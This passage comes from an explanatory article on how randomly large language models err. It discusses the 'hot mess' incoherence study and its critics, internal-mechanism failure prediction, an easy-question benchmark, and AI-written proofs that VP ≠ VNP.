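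None of these experiments measured how unfamiliar the questions were, which is separate from how hard they were. Multiplying two twelve-digit numbers is a familiar kind of task but hard to do without written steps, while the question about the dravel is new but easy. GPQA and MMLU are standard tests in English, and their hardest questions may be hard because they need many steps or an obscure fact. The study therefore shows that errors on hard tasks often scatter, but not whether errors on unfamiliar prompts do.

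### Criticism and replies

The study quickly drew criticism on the LessWrong forum, much of it directed at the paper's claims about AI safety. Hägele and colleagues argued that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objected that measuring incoherence as a ratio cannot support this, because a very capable model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would score as highly incoherent while making almost no errors.

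The error-incoherence ratio can rise as a model improves. If bias² falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.2 to 0.1, total error drops from 0.6 to 0.2, but the ratio rises from 0.33 to 0.5. One of the researchers replied that they meant to describe what the remaining errors look like, not how many there are. They also conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They revised their blog post to clarify that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors.

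RobertM also disputed the results on model size, noting that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most experiments. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. The researcher replied that two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison showed a robust rise. But those two settings are weak evidence about large language models. One is the artificial task with very small networks, and the other is a survey by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), in which 11 people ranked machines, animals, humans and organisations by either intelligence or coherence. In their online summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the evidence better than the paper's emphasis on larger models being more incoherent.

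The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of a question's options, while a long one can plausibly justify more. Long attempts would then end in more varied answers whether a model or a person was reasoning. A model may also reason longer in runs where it has already become uncertain, in which case the length would be a result of the uncertainty, not its cause. Comparing attempts at the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule out either of these explanations.

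In any case, users can treat unusually long reasoning about a question as a sign that the model is more likely to give a different answer if run again.

### Predicting failure from inside the model

Huang and colleagues provide evidence on a different aspect of randomness, namely whether one can tell in advance that an answer will be wrong. Their method, described in the background section, checks whether a model still uses a known internal mechanism when an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. Let $V$ be the part of the network's activity that represents, say, whether a price lies within a range, and let $B$ be everything else about the prompt. The method takes $V$ from the new prompt, inserts it into runs on several familiar prompts and averages the probability of the model's original answer $Y$:

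$$P(Y \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\left[P(Y \mid V, B)\right]$$

A low average suggests that something other than the mechanism produced the answer. A second method measures how close $V$ lies to the boundary between two values, such as "in range" and "out of range" for a price. If $V$ is near the boundary, this suggests that the answer is wrong.

Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, ranging from picking the right name in a sentence to multiple-choice exams. On familiar versions of the tasks, a model's confidence was about as good as its internal mechanism at predicting whether its answer was correct. The mechanism was clearly better only on unfamiliar versions. A confidence score can therefore stop being informative on unfamiliar prompts, where users need it most.

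Because a measurement taken inside the model can predict errors after a shift, at least some of those errors must have a cause that is present before the model writes its answer, rather than being pure accidents of sampling. The wrong answers themselves may still not be systematic. A model whose mechanism has failed might give the same wrong answer every time or make a new guess in each run, and the check would predict failure in both cases.

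### Easy questions that models sometimes miss

Models also make inconsistent errors on tasks that are not hard for people or unusual. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 simple questions, some with pictures, that it would be surprising to see a leading model get wrong. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, called families.

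They tested 18 models and reported these results for the best five:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Families solved when one success in four tries is enough | 100% |
| Families solved when the model must be right consistently | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The best models could therefore solve every family, but not reliably. The difference between the last two measures was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable of the 18 models and 80.1 for the least reliable.

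These figures also give a hint about how the errors are distributed. Suppose that the strict measure requires four correct answers to each of the four variants, and that each answer has an independent 3 per cent chance of being wrong. A model would then solve only

$$0.97^{16} \approx 0.61$$

or 61 per cent of the families. The actual average of 86 per cent would mean that errors cluster, with some questions causing trouble repeatedly while most cause none. On this reading the errors lie between the two extremes. They are not a fixed set of questions that a model always fails, and they are not evenly spread bad luck either.

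Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. A model that misreads a picture can reason correctly from the wrong description and still reach a wrong answer. Counting mugs is a familiar idea to a model trained on the web, so these failures can happen without a strange prompt. They may come from a weak skill that usually works but sometimes fails.

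### New proofs as counterevidence

The same generation of models has solved problems whose answers could not have been in any training data. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question mathematicians had been trying to settle since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

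The theorem concerns two similar-looking quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the *determinant* is $ad - bc$ and the *permanent* is $ad + bc$. For larger tables, shortcuts keep the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant manageable. The proofs establish that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, so the number of steps it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Both proofs have versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify line by line.

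Kelly and colleagues begin their paper with the same contrast. They compare failures on simple tasks with AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked version of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how prime numbers are distributed.

A long proof is a severe test of the idea that models produce nonsense beyond their training data, because one invalid step can ruin the proof. These proofs are new, but a model can build a new proof from definitions, earlier theorems and methods of argument that it has learned, so a problem that nobody has solved may still fall within what the model has learned. A task that is trivial for a person may also fall outside what a model has learned, as applying F1 twice did for the letter models, which had practised F1 followed by F2.

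The proofs are weaker evidence about reliability. A proof checker can reject any number of failed attempts, so one success is enough. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt, it would have a 99.3 per cent chance of finding at least one in 5,000 attempts, but only a one in a trillion chance of succeeding four times in a row. A user who asks a chatbot a question once and can't check the reply depends on the success rate of a single attempt.
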